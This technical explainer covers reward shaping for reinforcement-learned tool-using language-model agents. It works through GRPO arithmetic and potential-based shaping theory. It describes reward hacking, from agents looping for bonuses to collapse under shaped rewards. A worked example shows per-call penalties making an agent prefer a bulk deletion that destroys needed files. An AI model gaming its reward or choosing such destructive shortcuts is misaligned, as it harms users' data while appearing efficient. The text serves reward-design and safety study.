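# Reward shaping and harmful tool choice: why a learning agent can come to prefer an unsafe tool

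## How an agent learns which tool to use

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts, a scoring rule turns the outcome into a number called the reward, and training adjusts the program so that whatever earned a high reward happens more often. Developers have applied this method to large language models at scale since 2022, and they now use it to train agents, which are models that carry out a task over many steps. An agent does this by running outside functions, called tools, such as a search, a calculator or a file deletion. No programmer specifies which tool suits which situation, so the agent's habits depend heavily on the reward. To guide learning, designers often add bonuses and penalties to a basic score for success. This practice, called reward shaping, can make an unsafe tool score better than a safe one.

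### One request, from start to finish

Suppose a user asks an agent to clear old files from a team's shared drive. The agent has tools to list the files, show a file's details (its owner, when somebody last opened it, and whether a backup exists), archive a file, and delete a file.

At each moment the agent is in some *state*. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) define a language model's state as the prompt plus the text generated so far, in their survey of the field, *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*. For an agent, that text includes anything its tools have returned. The drive also has a state, most of which never appears in the text. If a folder holds the only copy of a contract, the agent can take this into account only after a tool call has looked it up.

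Strictly, an *action* is the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. When an agent uses tools, it is more convenient to count a whole step as one action, as Nong, Wen and Liu (2026) do in *LexiHorizon*, a training method for web-search agents. Each step is some reasoning followed by either a tool call (an action in which the agent runs an outside function) or a final answer. The *policy* is the rule, learned in training, that the agent uses to choose its next action. Here the policy is the language model, which assigns a probability to every possible continuation. After listing the files on the drive, for example, it might assign 70% to looking up a file's details and 20% to deleting the file straight away. An *episode* runs from the request to the final answer, or until the agent reaches a limit on steps or text.

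The *return* from step $t$ adds up the rewards still to come:

$$G_t = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k R_{t+k+1}$$

$R$ is the reward at a single step, and the *discount* $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks rewards that arrive later. If the clean-up takes five actions and the agent gets a reward of 1 only for the last, then with $\gamma = 0.9$ the return from the start is $0.9^4$, about 0.66. An agent that finishes in three actions gets 0.81. So a discount below 1 favours short episodes even without an explicit penalty for length. Yang and colleagues point this out and find that nearly all training of language models sets $\gamma$ to 1, which makes the return from the start equal to the episode's total reward.

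### From reward to habit

A language model produces only text, so a tool call must be text in an agreed form. *ToolRL* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2025) lists the available tools in the prompt. The model writes its reasoning, then a structured record between two markers that contains a tool's name and parameters. Software outside the model parses the record and runs the function, so if the model writes the name of the deletion tool and a file path, the software deletes the file. The software then inserts the function's output into the conversation, where it becomes part of the next state.

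Training samples many episodes, scores them and changes the model's parameters $\theta$. Most current methods build on the policy gradient, which moves the parameters in the direction

$$\sum_t A \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

where $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability the policy gave to action $a_t$ in state $s_t$. The advantage $A$ measures how much better the episode scored than some standard of comparison. A positive advantage pushes up the probability of the actions in that episode, and a negative one pushes it down. Only text that the policy wrote enters the sum. Nong and colleagues, for instance, keep the tools' outputs as context for the next step and leave them out of the update.

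The standard of comparison differs between methods. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese developer DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), compares several attempts at the same request with one another. If the attempts earn rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, attempt $i$ gets the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

The reasoning model in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) trained on 16 attempts per question. Qian and colleagues use four, which is few enough to work by hand. Let four attempts at the drive request go as follows, with a reward of 1 for a cleared drive and 0 otherwise:

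| Attempt | What happens | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lists the files, looks up details, deletes the old ones | 1 | +1 |
| 2 | Lists the files twice, then deletes the old ones | 1 | +1 |
| 3 | Writes a call the software cannot parse, then gives up | 0 | −1 |
| 4 | Answers without calling any tool | 0 | −1 |

The mean reward is 0.5 and each reward is 0.5 away from it, so the standard deviation is also 0.5. Full GRPO also limits how far one update can move the policy, but this calculation determines the signs and relative sizes.

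When the reward arrives only at the end, as in the simplest version in *DeepSeekMath*, every token of an attempt receives the same advantage. The needless second listing in attempt 2 becomes more likely along with everything else in that attempt, and so does deleting without looking up the details first. Over many groups, some of these accidental increases should cancel out, because useless calls will turn up in failed attempts too. But training discourages a habit only if episodes with it earn less than episodes without it.

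### Why designers add to the reward

A reward that depends only on final success is *sparse*, so the agent may take thirty actions and receive one number. On hard requests, that number often gives it nothing to learn from. If a single attempt succeeds one time in twenty, a group of four contains no success about 81% of the time. All four rewards are then equal, and every advantage is zero. *ToolVision* (2026), a method for teaching models to use image tools, notes that some questions in these all-failed groups become solvable with a tool. Those are the cases in which learning to call one would matter most.

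A second complaint is that the final score gives no direct feedback on the choice of tool. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) notes that an unnecessary call carries no penalty as long as the final answer is right. *Thinking with Programming Vision* (2025) attributes brittle behaviour, including abnormal rates of tool calling, to sparse rewards.

Designers therefore add *shaping terms*, amounts added to or taken from the reward to guide learning. There is decent evidence that finer-grained scoring improves competence. In *MATCH*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model with a graded score for each tool call, and it reached 72.19% accuracy on API-Bank, a tool-use benchmark. With a pass-or-fail reward instead, accuracy was 64.82%.

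*MUA-RL* (2025) returns to a simple reward of 1 for completing the task and 0 otherwise. It argues that more elaborate rewards can discourage trial and error, and that under the simple reward an agent cannot earn anything for well-formed calls alone. These reasons seem right, but the simple reward still leaves out any harm that the test for success does not measure.

### The usual shaping terms

Five kinds recur in work on tools, and one reward may contain several of them.

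- *Valid format.* This term pays for output that software can parse, without which no tool runs at all. Nong and colleagues subtract 0.1 for an invalid tool call and 0.2 for a block of reasoning that the model never closes. A close relative in *SEARL* (2026) pays for each call that executes and returns valid output.

- *Correct tool.* Here the agent earns partial credit for picking the right function, which designers usually judge against a reference solution. Abdelaziz, Munawar and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesize and Reward*, added such a term after pilot runs in which their models learned to write valid calls well before they reliably chose the right tools. Liu and colleagues give 0.4 for the tool's name, 0.3 for the names of its arguments and 0.3 for their values. They pay for arguments only when the tool is right, since otherwise a wrong tool with matching arguments would still earn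 something.

- *Useful-call bonus.* The purpose is to keep the agent searching when one query is unlikely to be enough. Nong and colleagues add 0.5% of the answer's score for each call, up to 15% at thirty calls, and a wrong answer gets no bonus however many calls it took. *AgentMath* (2025) also restricts its tool bonus to correct answers, so as not to reward mistaken calls.

- *Charge per call.* Calls cost money and time, and each output stays in the model's context, where the model must process it again on every later turn. Ye, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *CARE-PO*, examined 221 episodes on GAIA, a benchmark of long question-answering tasks, and judged 68% of all calls removable without breaking the chain of evidence behind the answer. Designers often soften the charge. Abdelaziz and colleagues let a task that needs four calls use six before the charge begins. Ye and colleagues also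 warn of the degenerate solution, a policy that makes no calls at all.

- *Length penalty.* This one discourages overlong output. In *ToolSciVer* (2026), which trains models to verify scientific claims, the penalty is zero up to a threshold and then grows steadily until the response reaches a hard limit. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports a length penalty in the training of a released model, on agent tasks as well as reasoning.

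Ye and colleagues' criterion for a removable call makes sense for question answering, where a superfluous search only wastes money. It would work badly for the shared drive. A lookup that confirms a file is safe to delete doesn't change what happens next, so it could look removable by the same criterion.

A reward term can also change tool use without referring to tools. Qian and colleagues tried adding a bonus for longer reasoning. In the smallest model they tested, the rate of correctly avoiding irrelevant tools fell from 56% of test cases to under 5%. The rate fell less, from 85% to 71%, in a 3-billion-parameter model from the same family, and rose by about 1.5 percentage points in a model from another family. Someone reading the reward formula would have had little reason to expect an effect on tool choice.

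GRPO can amplify the effect of small reward terms. For example, if four attempts all clear the drive, using two, three, three and four calls, and the reward function deducts 0.02 per call, the rewards are 0.96, 0.94, 0.94 and 0.92. Their standard deviation is about 0.014, so the advantages are +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. In the earlier table, the difference between success and failure produced advantages of only +1 and −1. Once the agent usually succeeds, most of the remaining learning signal therefore comes from the per-call penalty. This amplification comes from dividing by the standard deviation. *DeepSeek-V3.2* subtracts the group mean but skips the division, so the same four attempts would get +0.02, 0, 0 and −0.02.

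### Base reward, shaped reward and intended value

The *base reward* is the reward for the task itself, before anyone adds a term to guide or speed up learning. The *shaped reward* is the base reward plus all the shaping terms, and it is what training maximises:

$$R_{\text{shaped}} = R_{\text{base}} + F$$

with $F$ the sum of the shaping terms. Some designs multiply instead of adding. Ye and colleagues, for example, scale the score for the task by an efficiency factor, and $F$ is then whatever difference the factor makes. Which side of the line a term falls on depends on the task. Qian and colleagues train on single steps, each with a reference call, so matching the reference is the task and the match score belongs to the base reward. For an agent whose task is to clear a drive, the same score would be a shaping term.

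The *intended value* is what the designer or user wants, including the avoidance of harms that the reward does not measure. On the shared drive, the base reward might be 1 if no file older than two years remains, but the user wants to free up space and keep anything a colleague still needs. Some training setups try to narrow this gap between reward and intended value. The *Kwai Keye-VL-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes scoring tool use on the validity of the calls, the final condition of the database, and a judge's assessment of whether that condition satisfies what the user meant. A run can pass the first two tests and fail the third. The judge's verdict is also only a measurement, and a judge with no way of knowing about the contract will not notice that it is gone.

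Keeping the three apart makes it possible to locate a fault. If an agent deletes the contract and still collects the full base reward, the base reward was already defective, and removing every shaping term would not fix it. If the careful policy scores highest under the base reward but the careless one scores highest under the shaped reward, the shaping caused the reversal. Yang and colleagues describe shaping as a way to speed up or steer learning without substantially altering the best policy. Potential-based shaping, which adds only the change in a score attached to states, is guaranteed to meet that aim, but most of the terms listed above are not.

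### What makes a tool harmful

A *harmful tool* is a tool, or a way of using one, whose effects the user would reject if they saw them. The harm may be certain or only possible.

The definition covers ways of using a tool because few tools are harmful in every state. Suppose that on Monday a shared drive holds an old contract and a backup server holds a second copy. Deleting the file from the drive frees space and loses nothing. On Tuesday somebody wipes the backup server, so the same call would now destroy the only copy. If the agent has not looked up the file's details, it acts on the same text both days, and its policy gives the deletion the same probability. The agent could tell the two cases apart only by making a *check*, a call to find out whether an action is safe or permitted before taking it.

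Sometimes only the user knows the missing fact. Qian and colleagues give the example of a user who wants a cinema ticket in San Jose at eleven at night but doesn't name the film or the date. The agent has the right tool for the request, one that buys tickets, but calling it at that point would mean buying a ticket to a film the user never chose. Their trained model asked for the missing details instead.

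The shaping terms for valid and correct calls do little to catch this. Abdelaziz and colleagues train on live simulated services, including a bank and a filesystem with 40 tools, where one call changes what the next can do. Their validity score gives equal weight to three checks: whether the tool exists, whether the required parameters are present and of the right type, and whether the call runs without error. A transfer from an empty account fails the last check. Deleting the contract would pass all three on both Monday and Tuesday.

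## When reward shaping changes the best policy

In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved that potential-based shaping never changes which policy is best, and that any other kind of added term will change it in some environments. They were explaining some well-known failures, and this section describes two of them first because tool bonuses can fail in the same way.

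### A bicycle and a football player

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a goal. In their first experiments they rewarded it for driving towards the goal and did not punish it for driving away. They reported that it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, though later accounts often say it circled the goal. The agent gained reward on the part of each lap that headed towards the goal and lost none on the part that headed away, so it returned to the same place with a net gain and could repeat the lap.

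Klassen's (2016) lecture on the theorem, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, gives a numerical example. The agent loses 1 point for every step and gains 100 for reaching the goal. If the designer adds 3 points for each step toward the goal, a step forward earns 2 and a step back loses 1. Each trip forward and back then earns 1 point, so an agent with enough time earns more by repeating these trips than by reaching the goal. If the designer also deducts 3 points for each step back, the round trip loses 2.

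The football case, which Ng and colleagues heard from David Andre and Astro Teller, has the same structure. Possession matters in football, so Andre and Teller rewarded their agent for touching the ball. It learned to stay beside the ball and vibrate, touching it as often as possible. The agent got a reward for each touch and no penalty for breaking contact. If the penalty for losing the ball had equalled the reward for gaining it, vibrating would have earned the agent nothing.

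### The theorem

Give every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its *potential*. The designer can choose these numbers freely. On the shared drive, $\Phi$ might be the share of old files that the agent has already cleared. A shaping term is *potential-based* if a step from state $s$ to state $s'$ pays

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

With such a term, the base reward and the shaped reward have the same best policies.

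The proof is short. Suppose an episode passes through the states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_N$. Its total shaping, with later payments discounted as usual, is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{N-1} \gamma^t \big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = \gamma^N \Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0)$$

Each potential in the middle enters the sum twice, with a plus sign when the agent arrives and a minus sign when it leaves, so the two cancel. If the potential is zero where the episode ends, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. No policy can affect this amount, because the agent is in $s_0$ before it acts. Shaping therefore changes every policy's expected return from $s_0$ by the same constant, and the ranking of the policies stays the same. In tasks that never end, the last term goes to zero if the discount is below 1 and the potentials are bounded.

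This argument preserves more than the winner. Klassen points out that near-optimal policies remain near-optimal, which matters because training rarely finds the exact optimum.

The $\gamma$ in the shaping term has to match the one in the return. Suppose a designer computes $F$ with $\gamma = 0.99$ but the training code adds up rewards without discounting, as most language model training does. An agent that idles in a state with potential −1 then earns $0.99 \times (-1) + 1 = 0.01$ per step, so a hundred idle steps earn as much as completing a task.

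The second half of the theorem is the converse, that for any additive term that is not potential-based, there is some environment in which it changes the best policy. The reason is easiest to see with $\gamma = 1$. If a term's total depended only on where a route starts and finishes, one could fix a reference state, define $\Phi(s)$ as the total collected on the way from there to $s$, and recover the potential-based form. So a term without that form must give different totals on two routes between the same two states, say 0.5 on one and 0.3 on the other. (The route with the higher total may just be the other one with a loop added, as with the bicycle.) If these two routes are the only options in an environment, and the base reward favours the 0.3 route by 0.1, then the shaped reward favours the 0.5 route by 0.1.

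Not every other shaping term changes the best policy. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, a review of the theory, notes that people sometimes wrongly infer from the converse that they all do. The converse only rules out a guarantee that holds in all environments. In a particular environment, the base reward may separate the policies by far more than the shaping term can shift them. For example, if one policy always clears the drive and another never does, a penalty of 0.02 per call will not reverse their order.

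But an agent's preferences can change even without a loop to exploit. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) makes this point about milestone bonuses. Giving each bonus only once stops the agent from collecting it repeatedly, but the bonus can still make one route score higher than another. A bonus on every step is worse in tasks that end because it favours longer episodes.

### What has to happen when the episode ends

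The proof needed the potential to be zero at the end of an episode. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example where it isn't. An agent chooses between two final states. The first has a base reward of 100 and a potential of 10, and the second has a base reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000. The shaped rewards for entering them are $100 + 10\gamma$ and $1000\gamma$, so shaping makes the second state the better choice for any $\gamma$ above 10/99, or about 0.1.

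Grześ's remedy is to set the potential to zero in the state where an episode stops, even if it stops at the step limit. The same state can keep its usual potential in episodes that pass through it. He had earlier proposed giving no shaping reward on the final step, but that doesn't work because the agent keeps the potential it had built up by the previous step.

On the shared drive, let $\Phi$ again be the share of old files cleared. An agent that clears all of them gains 1 in shaping reward along the way and loses 1 on the final step, while an agent that clears half gains 0.5 and loses 0.5. Without the final deduction, the shaping would add a second reward for emptying the drive.

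The shaping reward for ending an episode can look perverse if one examines only that step. In a navigation task from *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026), the potential is negative and rises towards zero as the agent nears the goal. Halfway there, it is about −0.5. If the agent then steps into lava, the episode ends, the potential jumps to zero, and the agent receives about +0.5 for that step. The best step towards the goal gives only about +0.12. Over the whole episode, the agent receives the same total shaping whether it dies or reaches the goal, so lava is never the optimal choice. However, the learning algorithm in that experiment, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), uses the rewards of single steps and sums over short stretches. The theorem establishes which policy is best, but not how an algorithm that relies on such short-term rewards will behave while it is still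 learning.

### A bonus for each tool call

Suppose a designer gives a bonus $b$ for every tool call, and the state describes only the shared drive. Looking up a file's details and reasoning without a tool both leave the state $s$ unchanged, but only the lookup earns $b$. A potential-based bonus would be $\Phi(s) - \Phi(s) = 0$ in both cases, so this bonus, which depends on the action, is not potential-based. Repeating the lookup produces a net gain in reward, just as the bicycle's laps did.

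A language model's state also includes the text so far, which records its tool calls. Let $n(s)$ be the number of calls made so far and set $\Phi(s) = b \cdot n(s)$. With $\gamma = 1$, each call raises the potential by exactly $b$, so the bonus already has the required form on every step except the last. On the last step the potential must fall back to zero, so an agent that made $n$ calls loses $bn$. The same construction works for any bonus that can be computed from the transcript, because the agent can never return to an earlier transcript and the sum of the bonuses so far is therefore always a valid potential. For these agents, the theorem applies if and only if the designer subtracts the accumulated bonus at the end.

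The designers of most tool bonuses let the agent keep them. *Learn the Ropes, Then Trust the Wins* (2025) gives agents +1 for success and −1 for failure, and adds 0.1 for each valid tool-calling turn up to a total of 1. The cap exists to discourage meaningless calls, and it does ensure that no failed episode outscores a successful one: a failure can reach 0 at most, and a success gets at least 1. Training maximises averages, though. Here are two policies with invented success rates, scored with the bonus at full weight:

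| Policy | Success rate | Calls | Average outcome reward | Bonus | Total, bonus kept | Total, bonus repaid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few calls | 95% | 2 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Many calls | 60% | 10 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 1.20 | 0.20 |

The bonus puts the much less reliable policy ahead, and repaying it restores the order.

A compromise is to deduct the bonuses only when the agent succeeds. In *ELLA*, Mirchandani, Karamcheti and Sadigh (2021) trained agents in a simulated maze to follow instructions such as putting a ball next to a key. The agent received a bonus for completing a helpful subtask, such as going to the ball, but only once per episode. If the agent completed the whole task, the program deducted all the bonuses on the final step. If it failed, it kept them, so it could still learn from the episode.

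This protects the best policy if some policy always succeeds and the bonuses kept after a failure always total less than the reward for success. The protection may not hold when even the best policy sometimes fails. Suppose success earns a reward of 1, and the best available policy succeeds half the time and earns no bonuses, for an average of 0.50. A policy that succeeds 45% of the time but keeps 0.2 after each failure averages 0.56. Mirchandani and colleagues require invariance only in states from which the agent can solve the task. That restriction matters for an agent working with unreliable tools.

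*HarnessMDP* (2026) trains a controller for the software around a language model whose parameters stay fixed. It proves that potentials which end at zero shift every policy's score by the same constant. It argues for learning the usefulness of particular actions from outcomes rather than prescribing bonuses for them. Its experiments set the potential to zero everywhere, so the controller is rewarded only for the quality of the final result.

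### Advice about actions

A designer may want to recommend an action, such as looking up the details before deleting, and not just a state. Work on older kinds of learner shows why a reward term alone can't do this safely.

Many of those learners keep a table of Q-values, which estimate the return for each action in each state, and usually pick the action with the highest value. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (2003) that a learner with potential-based shaping makes the same updates as an unshaped learner whose Q-values for state $s$ begin at $\Phi(s)$ instead of zero. Bahrpeyma adds that the two behave identically only if their rule for choosing actions is unaffected by adding the same constant to every Q-value in a state, which is true of picking the highest value.

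In the same year, Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan extended the idea to potentials that also depend on the action. One version pays $\gamma\,\Phi(s', a') - \Phi(s, a)$, where $a'$ is the agent's next action. The sum still telescopes, but if the final potential is zero, it leaves $-\Phi(s_0, a_0)$, which depends on the agent's first action. If the potential is 0.3 for a lookup and 0 for a deletion, the shaped return of starting with a lookup drops by 0.3. An agent that followed only the shaped returns would tend to avoid the lookup, the action the potential was meant to encourage. To correct for this, the agent adds $\Phi(s, a)$ back to the table's entries when it chooses an action.

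A model trained with GRPO has no table to correct. If a designer added this kind of advice to the reward and did nothing else, attempts that began with the recommended lookup would score 0.3 lower than otherwise equal attempts, and training would make the lookup rarer.

### Why the shaping cancels under GRPO

All the attempts in a GRPO group answer the same request, so they start from the same state $s_0$. Take the basic version, with a single reward for the whole episode, and suppose a designer adds potential-based shaping with $\gamma = 1$ and a potential of zero at the end. If attempt $i$ had reward $R_i$, it now has

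$$R_i' = R_i - \Phi(s_0)$$

The group mean falls by the same $\Phi(s_0)$, so

$$R_i' - \text{mean}(R') = R_i - \text{mean}(R)$$

The standard deviation doesn't change either. The shaping therefore neither helps nor harms training, because every advantage and every update to the model is exactly what it would be without the shaping.

It is useless in particular where designers most want help, in groups where every attempt fails. Take four failed attempts with a bonus of 0.1 per call:

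| Attempt | Calls | Bonus kept | Advantage | Bonus repaid | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.1 | −1.41 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.3 | +1.41 | 0 | 0 |

If the bonus is taken back, the model learns nothing from the group, just as it would without shaping, but if the bonus is kept, the model learns to make more calls.

Shaping can help again if the method gives each step its own credit. The return from step $t$ onwards contains $-\Phi(s_t)$, which differs from step to step but doesn't depend on the action taken at step $t$. Subtracting such an amount doesn't change the average direction of the update and can make the update less noisy. *World Potential Model* (2026) computes a return for every step from estimated progress and standardises these returns across all the steps in the group, so two actions in the same attempt can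 get different advantages. *PGPO* (2026) estimates potentials from group statistics and turns the difference in potential across a single step into part of the advantage.

The invariance proof does not apply to a single one-step difference in potential, because the differences cancel only when summed over the whole episode. A one-step difference is only as good as the potential used to compute it. If $\Phi$ is the share of old files cleared, deleting a file without a lookup earns credit immediately, and a method that looked only one step ahead would leave out the later terms that cancel it.

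Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, describes a severe case of this. Wang trained agents with between 1.7 and 8 billion parameters, partly on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. At each step the agent predicted what it would observe next, and a program scored the prediction between 0 and 1. The agent's reward included 0.1 times the change in that score. Over an episode this term adds at most 0.1, compared with 10 for completing the task. Yet all eleven runs that used both this term and GRPO's usual division by the standard deviation collapsed. On ALFWorld, prediction accuracy approached 100% and the success rate approached zero as the agents settled into situations where nothing unexpected happened.

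The prediction reward resembles potential-based shaping but doesn't qualify as it, because it scores the agent's own predictions and so depends on the policy as well as the state, and because it does not return to zero at the end of an episode. But Wang traces the collapse to the way the software computed advantages. It pooled the individual steps of a group, up to about 200 of them, and compared each step's own reward with the others. It never used episode totals, so the prediction rewards could not cancel out over an episode. When every attempt in a group failed, most of the remaining variation came from the prediction reward, and dividing by the standard deviation magnified it to full strength regardless of its coefficient. Reducing the coefficient from 0.1 to 0.01 didn't help, and success still ended at 1% or less. When only the division was removed, the agents did as well as agents with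 no prediction reward, but no better.

Wang worked alone and in simulated environments, but most of the evidence comes from preregistered controlled comparisons, and the algebra for the failed groups is simple enough to check by hand. A small bound on the total shaping per episode therefore gives little reassurance unless the training method uses that total.

### Shaping that changes during training

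So far $\Phi$ has been fixed. In practice designers often revise the guidance as the agent improves, or derive it from a model that is itself still learning. Bahrpeyma sets out when the guarantee survives this. The main result, which Devlin and Kudenko proved in 2012, covers a term of the form

$$F_k = \gamma\,\Phi_{k+1}(s') - \Phi_k(s)$$

where $\Phi_k$ is the version of the potential in force at step $k$. The number added when the agent arrives in a state is then the same number subtracted when it leaves, even if the designer revises the potential at every step. The sum telescopes to $-\Phi_0(s_0)$, again provided that the potential at the end is fixed at zero.

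Implementations can easily break this pairing. Some methods store old episodes and train on them again. If the program recalculates the arrival term with a newer potential but keeps the old departure term, the two no longer cancel. Recalculating both with the current potential restores the right form, although the learner's problem then changes slightly each time the potential changes. GRPO also requires all attempts in a group to have the same starting potential. Otherwise they begin from different constants, and subtracting the group mean no longer removes them.

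A potential computed from the learner's own policy or value estimates is harder to justify. Bahrpeyma argues that invariance could then hold only for an enlarged problem whose state includes the learner's internals, so the best policy for the original task could still change.

Another option is to fade a bonus out, so that the agent finishes training on the base reward alone. The best policy at the end of training is then the best one under the base reward, but the agent may no longer be able to learn it. When Wang lowered the bonus's coefficient gradually, the agent still collapsed. The coefficient had fallen only to 0.068, about two thirds of its initial value, when performance began to decline. None of the interventions Wang tested revived an agent once it had collapsed on ALFWorld. The only schedule that avoided collapse removed the bonus early, while success rates were still rising.

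Some terms outside the potential-based form are also safe, but only under extra conditions. Bahrpeyma describes two methods from Forbes and colleagues. The first, from 2024, allows any bonus and subtracts it again in parts, as long as the full amount is subtracted by the end of the episode and no subtraction depends on bonuses still to come. The second, from 2025, uses the learner's own value estimates to adjust a bonus whenever it would make a worse action rank above a better one. On Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in which rewards are very rare, the second method kept the benefit of an exploration bonus, whereas earlier potential-based corrections did no better than having no bonus. That fits the GRPO result, in which subtracting the full bonus also removed its benefit. The second method's guarantee requires that training settle on a stable policy, which a designer can't be sure of beforehand.

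### What the theorem preserves

The theorem shows that potential-based shaping preserves the best policy under the base reward, whatever that reward measures. On the shared drive, the base reward was 1 if no file older than two years remained. Suppose a colleague still needs the old contract where it is. A careful agent leaves it there and scores 0, and an agent that deletes it scores 1. No choice of $\Phi$ can reverse this order. A penalty for deleting a file without first looking up its details, if it still counts at the end of the episode, is not potential-based and could make the careful policy score higher. Changing the best policy is a fault in a shaping term only if the base reward's best policy was the right one.

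Often the safe and unsafe policies earn the same base reward. If archiving the contract also counts as clearing it, an agent that checks the files and archives the contract scores 1, and so does an agent that deletes everything without looking. Potential-based shaping preserves this tie, so which policy the agent settles on depends on how learning proceeds. By Wiewiora's equivalence, a table-based learner whose potential is the share of files cleared starts out preferring states in which more files are cleared. If deleting is the quickest way to reach those states, the learner will probably try it first, and once deleting has earned the full reward, nothing in the base reward favours switching to checking.

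## How a harmful tool can score as the efficient one

A penalty for each tool call is not potential-based if it still counts against the agent when the episode ends, so it can change which policy is best. Whether it does so in a particular task depends mostly on how large the penalty for a call is compared with the penalty for harm.

### Two ways to clear the drive

Suppose the agent can clear the shared drive in two ways. On path A it makes three checks, for the files' owners, their last use and their backups, and then deletes only what nobody needs. That takes four calls. Path B is the shortcut, a single bulk deletion of everything old, which destroys needed files with probability 0.08. Both paths earn a task credit of 1, whether or not harm occurs. Each call costs 0.05, and the reward function deducts an amount $D$ when needed files are gone. The average rewards are

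$$R_A = 1 - 4 \times 0.05 = 0.80$$

$$R_B = 1 - 0.05 - 0.08D = 0.95 - 0.08D$$

B scores higher whenever $D$ is below $0.15/0.08 = 1.875$. Even if a designer sets $D = 1$, making the penalty for losing needed files equal to the value of the whole task, B still scores higher, 0.87 to 0.80.

Suppose that, on the same scale, the user's actual loss is 5 when needed files are lost and 0.01 for each call. Then A is worth 0.96 to the user and B is worth $1 - 0.01 - 0.40 = 0.59$. Training on the reward with $D = 1$ therefore favours B, even though A is much better for the user.

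In *TAP*, Dong, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained agents with similar numbers. They built SafeTask, a set of 1,295 tool-use tasks in which the request is harmless but a hidden hazard is sometimes present. The median hazard probability is 0.08, the median charge per call is 0.05 and the median charge for harm is 0.70. Their rule for a catastrophe is harsher than the one above, because the agent also loses its task credit and scores $-D$ regardless of how many calls it made. Under that rule, B would average $0.92 \times 0.95 - 0.08D$, and the threshold would fall from 1.875 to 0.925, which is still above the median charge for harm.

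In one of these tasks, the agent has to retire three old pricing tables from a retailer's data warehouse. In 10% of episodes, the tables hold the only copy of 1,126 approved prices. The shortcut drops all three tables and closes the ticket, which takes two calls and averages 0.74 under the published reward formula. The careful path takes seven calls and loses a further 0.20 for the call that checks for dependencies, so it scores only 0.45 even when the check finds no problem. Dong and colleagues deliberately selected tasks like this, discarding any in which the shortcut didn't beat the best safe path by at least 0.03. SafeTask therefore shows that reasonable-looking penalties can favour the shortcut, but not how often designers choose such penalties.

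### The general condition

For each path, let $s$ be the average task credit, $n$ the number of calls, $b$ the bonuses and $h$ the probability of harm, and let $c$ be the charge per call. The average reward is $s - cn + b - Dh$, so B outscores A when

$$(s_B - s_A) + c\,(n_A - n_B) + (b_B - b_A) > D\,(h_B - h_A)$$

The left side adds up B's advantages in success, call cost and bonuses. The right side is B's extra expected penalty for harm. In the example, the condition is $0 + 0.15 + 0 > 0.08D$. Dong and colleagues derive the same result for a choice between acting directly and checking first. Checking has the higher average reward only if it lowers the reward by no more than the probability of harm times the reward lost to harm.

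A bonus of 0.02 for each valid call would give A 0.08 and B 0.02, which lowers the threshold for $D$ to 1.125. But a bonus that only the harmful tool earns would raise the threshold.

The threshold also depends on how much riskier B is than A. If the bulk deletion did damage in only 1% of episodes, $D$ would have to exceed 15 for A to score higher. Imperfect checks also raise the threshold. If they catch only half of the dangerous cases, A still destroys needed files 4% of the time, so B's extra risk is 0.04 and the threshold doubles to 3.75.

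In *ROSARL*, Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023) prove a more general version for tasks that end in either a safe or an unsafe state. They give a penalty size above which every optimal policy makes an unsafe ending as unlikely as possible, whatever the other rewards are. This threshold is higher when the longest episodes are longer and when the agent's choices have less influence on whether the ending is safe. In their simplest example, the agent loses 1 point per step, the unsafe state is one step away and the goal is two steps away. The best policy is to go straight to the unsafe state if entering it loses the agent only the usual 1 point, and to go to the goal if entering the unsafe state loses it more than 2.

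### Harm that is missing, underpriced or unseen

A harmful tool can score higher than a safe one because the reward omits the harm, penalizes it too lightly, or depends on a grader that fails to detect it.

If the harm is missing from the reward, $D$ is zero and B wins by 0.95 to 0.80, however likely or severe the damage is. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) describes a small world of this kind. The agent gains 50 points at the goal and loses 1 per step, and a box stands in its way. If it takes the shorter route, it pushes the box into a position where it can't move it back. A hidden score deducts 5 or 10 points for this, but the agent's reward does not, so the shorter route earns more reward. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) had warned that an agent might cause major disruption for even a tiny advantage in its task if its objective covered only one aspect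 of the environment. The three calls saved in the drive example are such an advantage.

A penalty that is too small is harder to spot than a missing one, since the designer may not know whether 1 or 2 is a large number. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) suggests converting a penalty into the probability of harm at which a risky option and a safe one score equally. For the drive, paths A and B score equally when that probability is $0.15/D$. With $D = 1$, the reward favours saving three calls at up to a 15% chance of destroying needed files. By the user's own valuations, the highest acceptable chance is $0.03/5$, or 0.6%.

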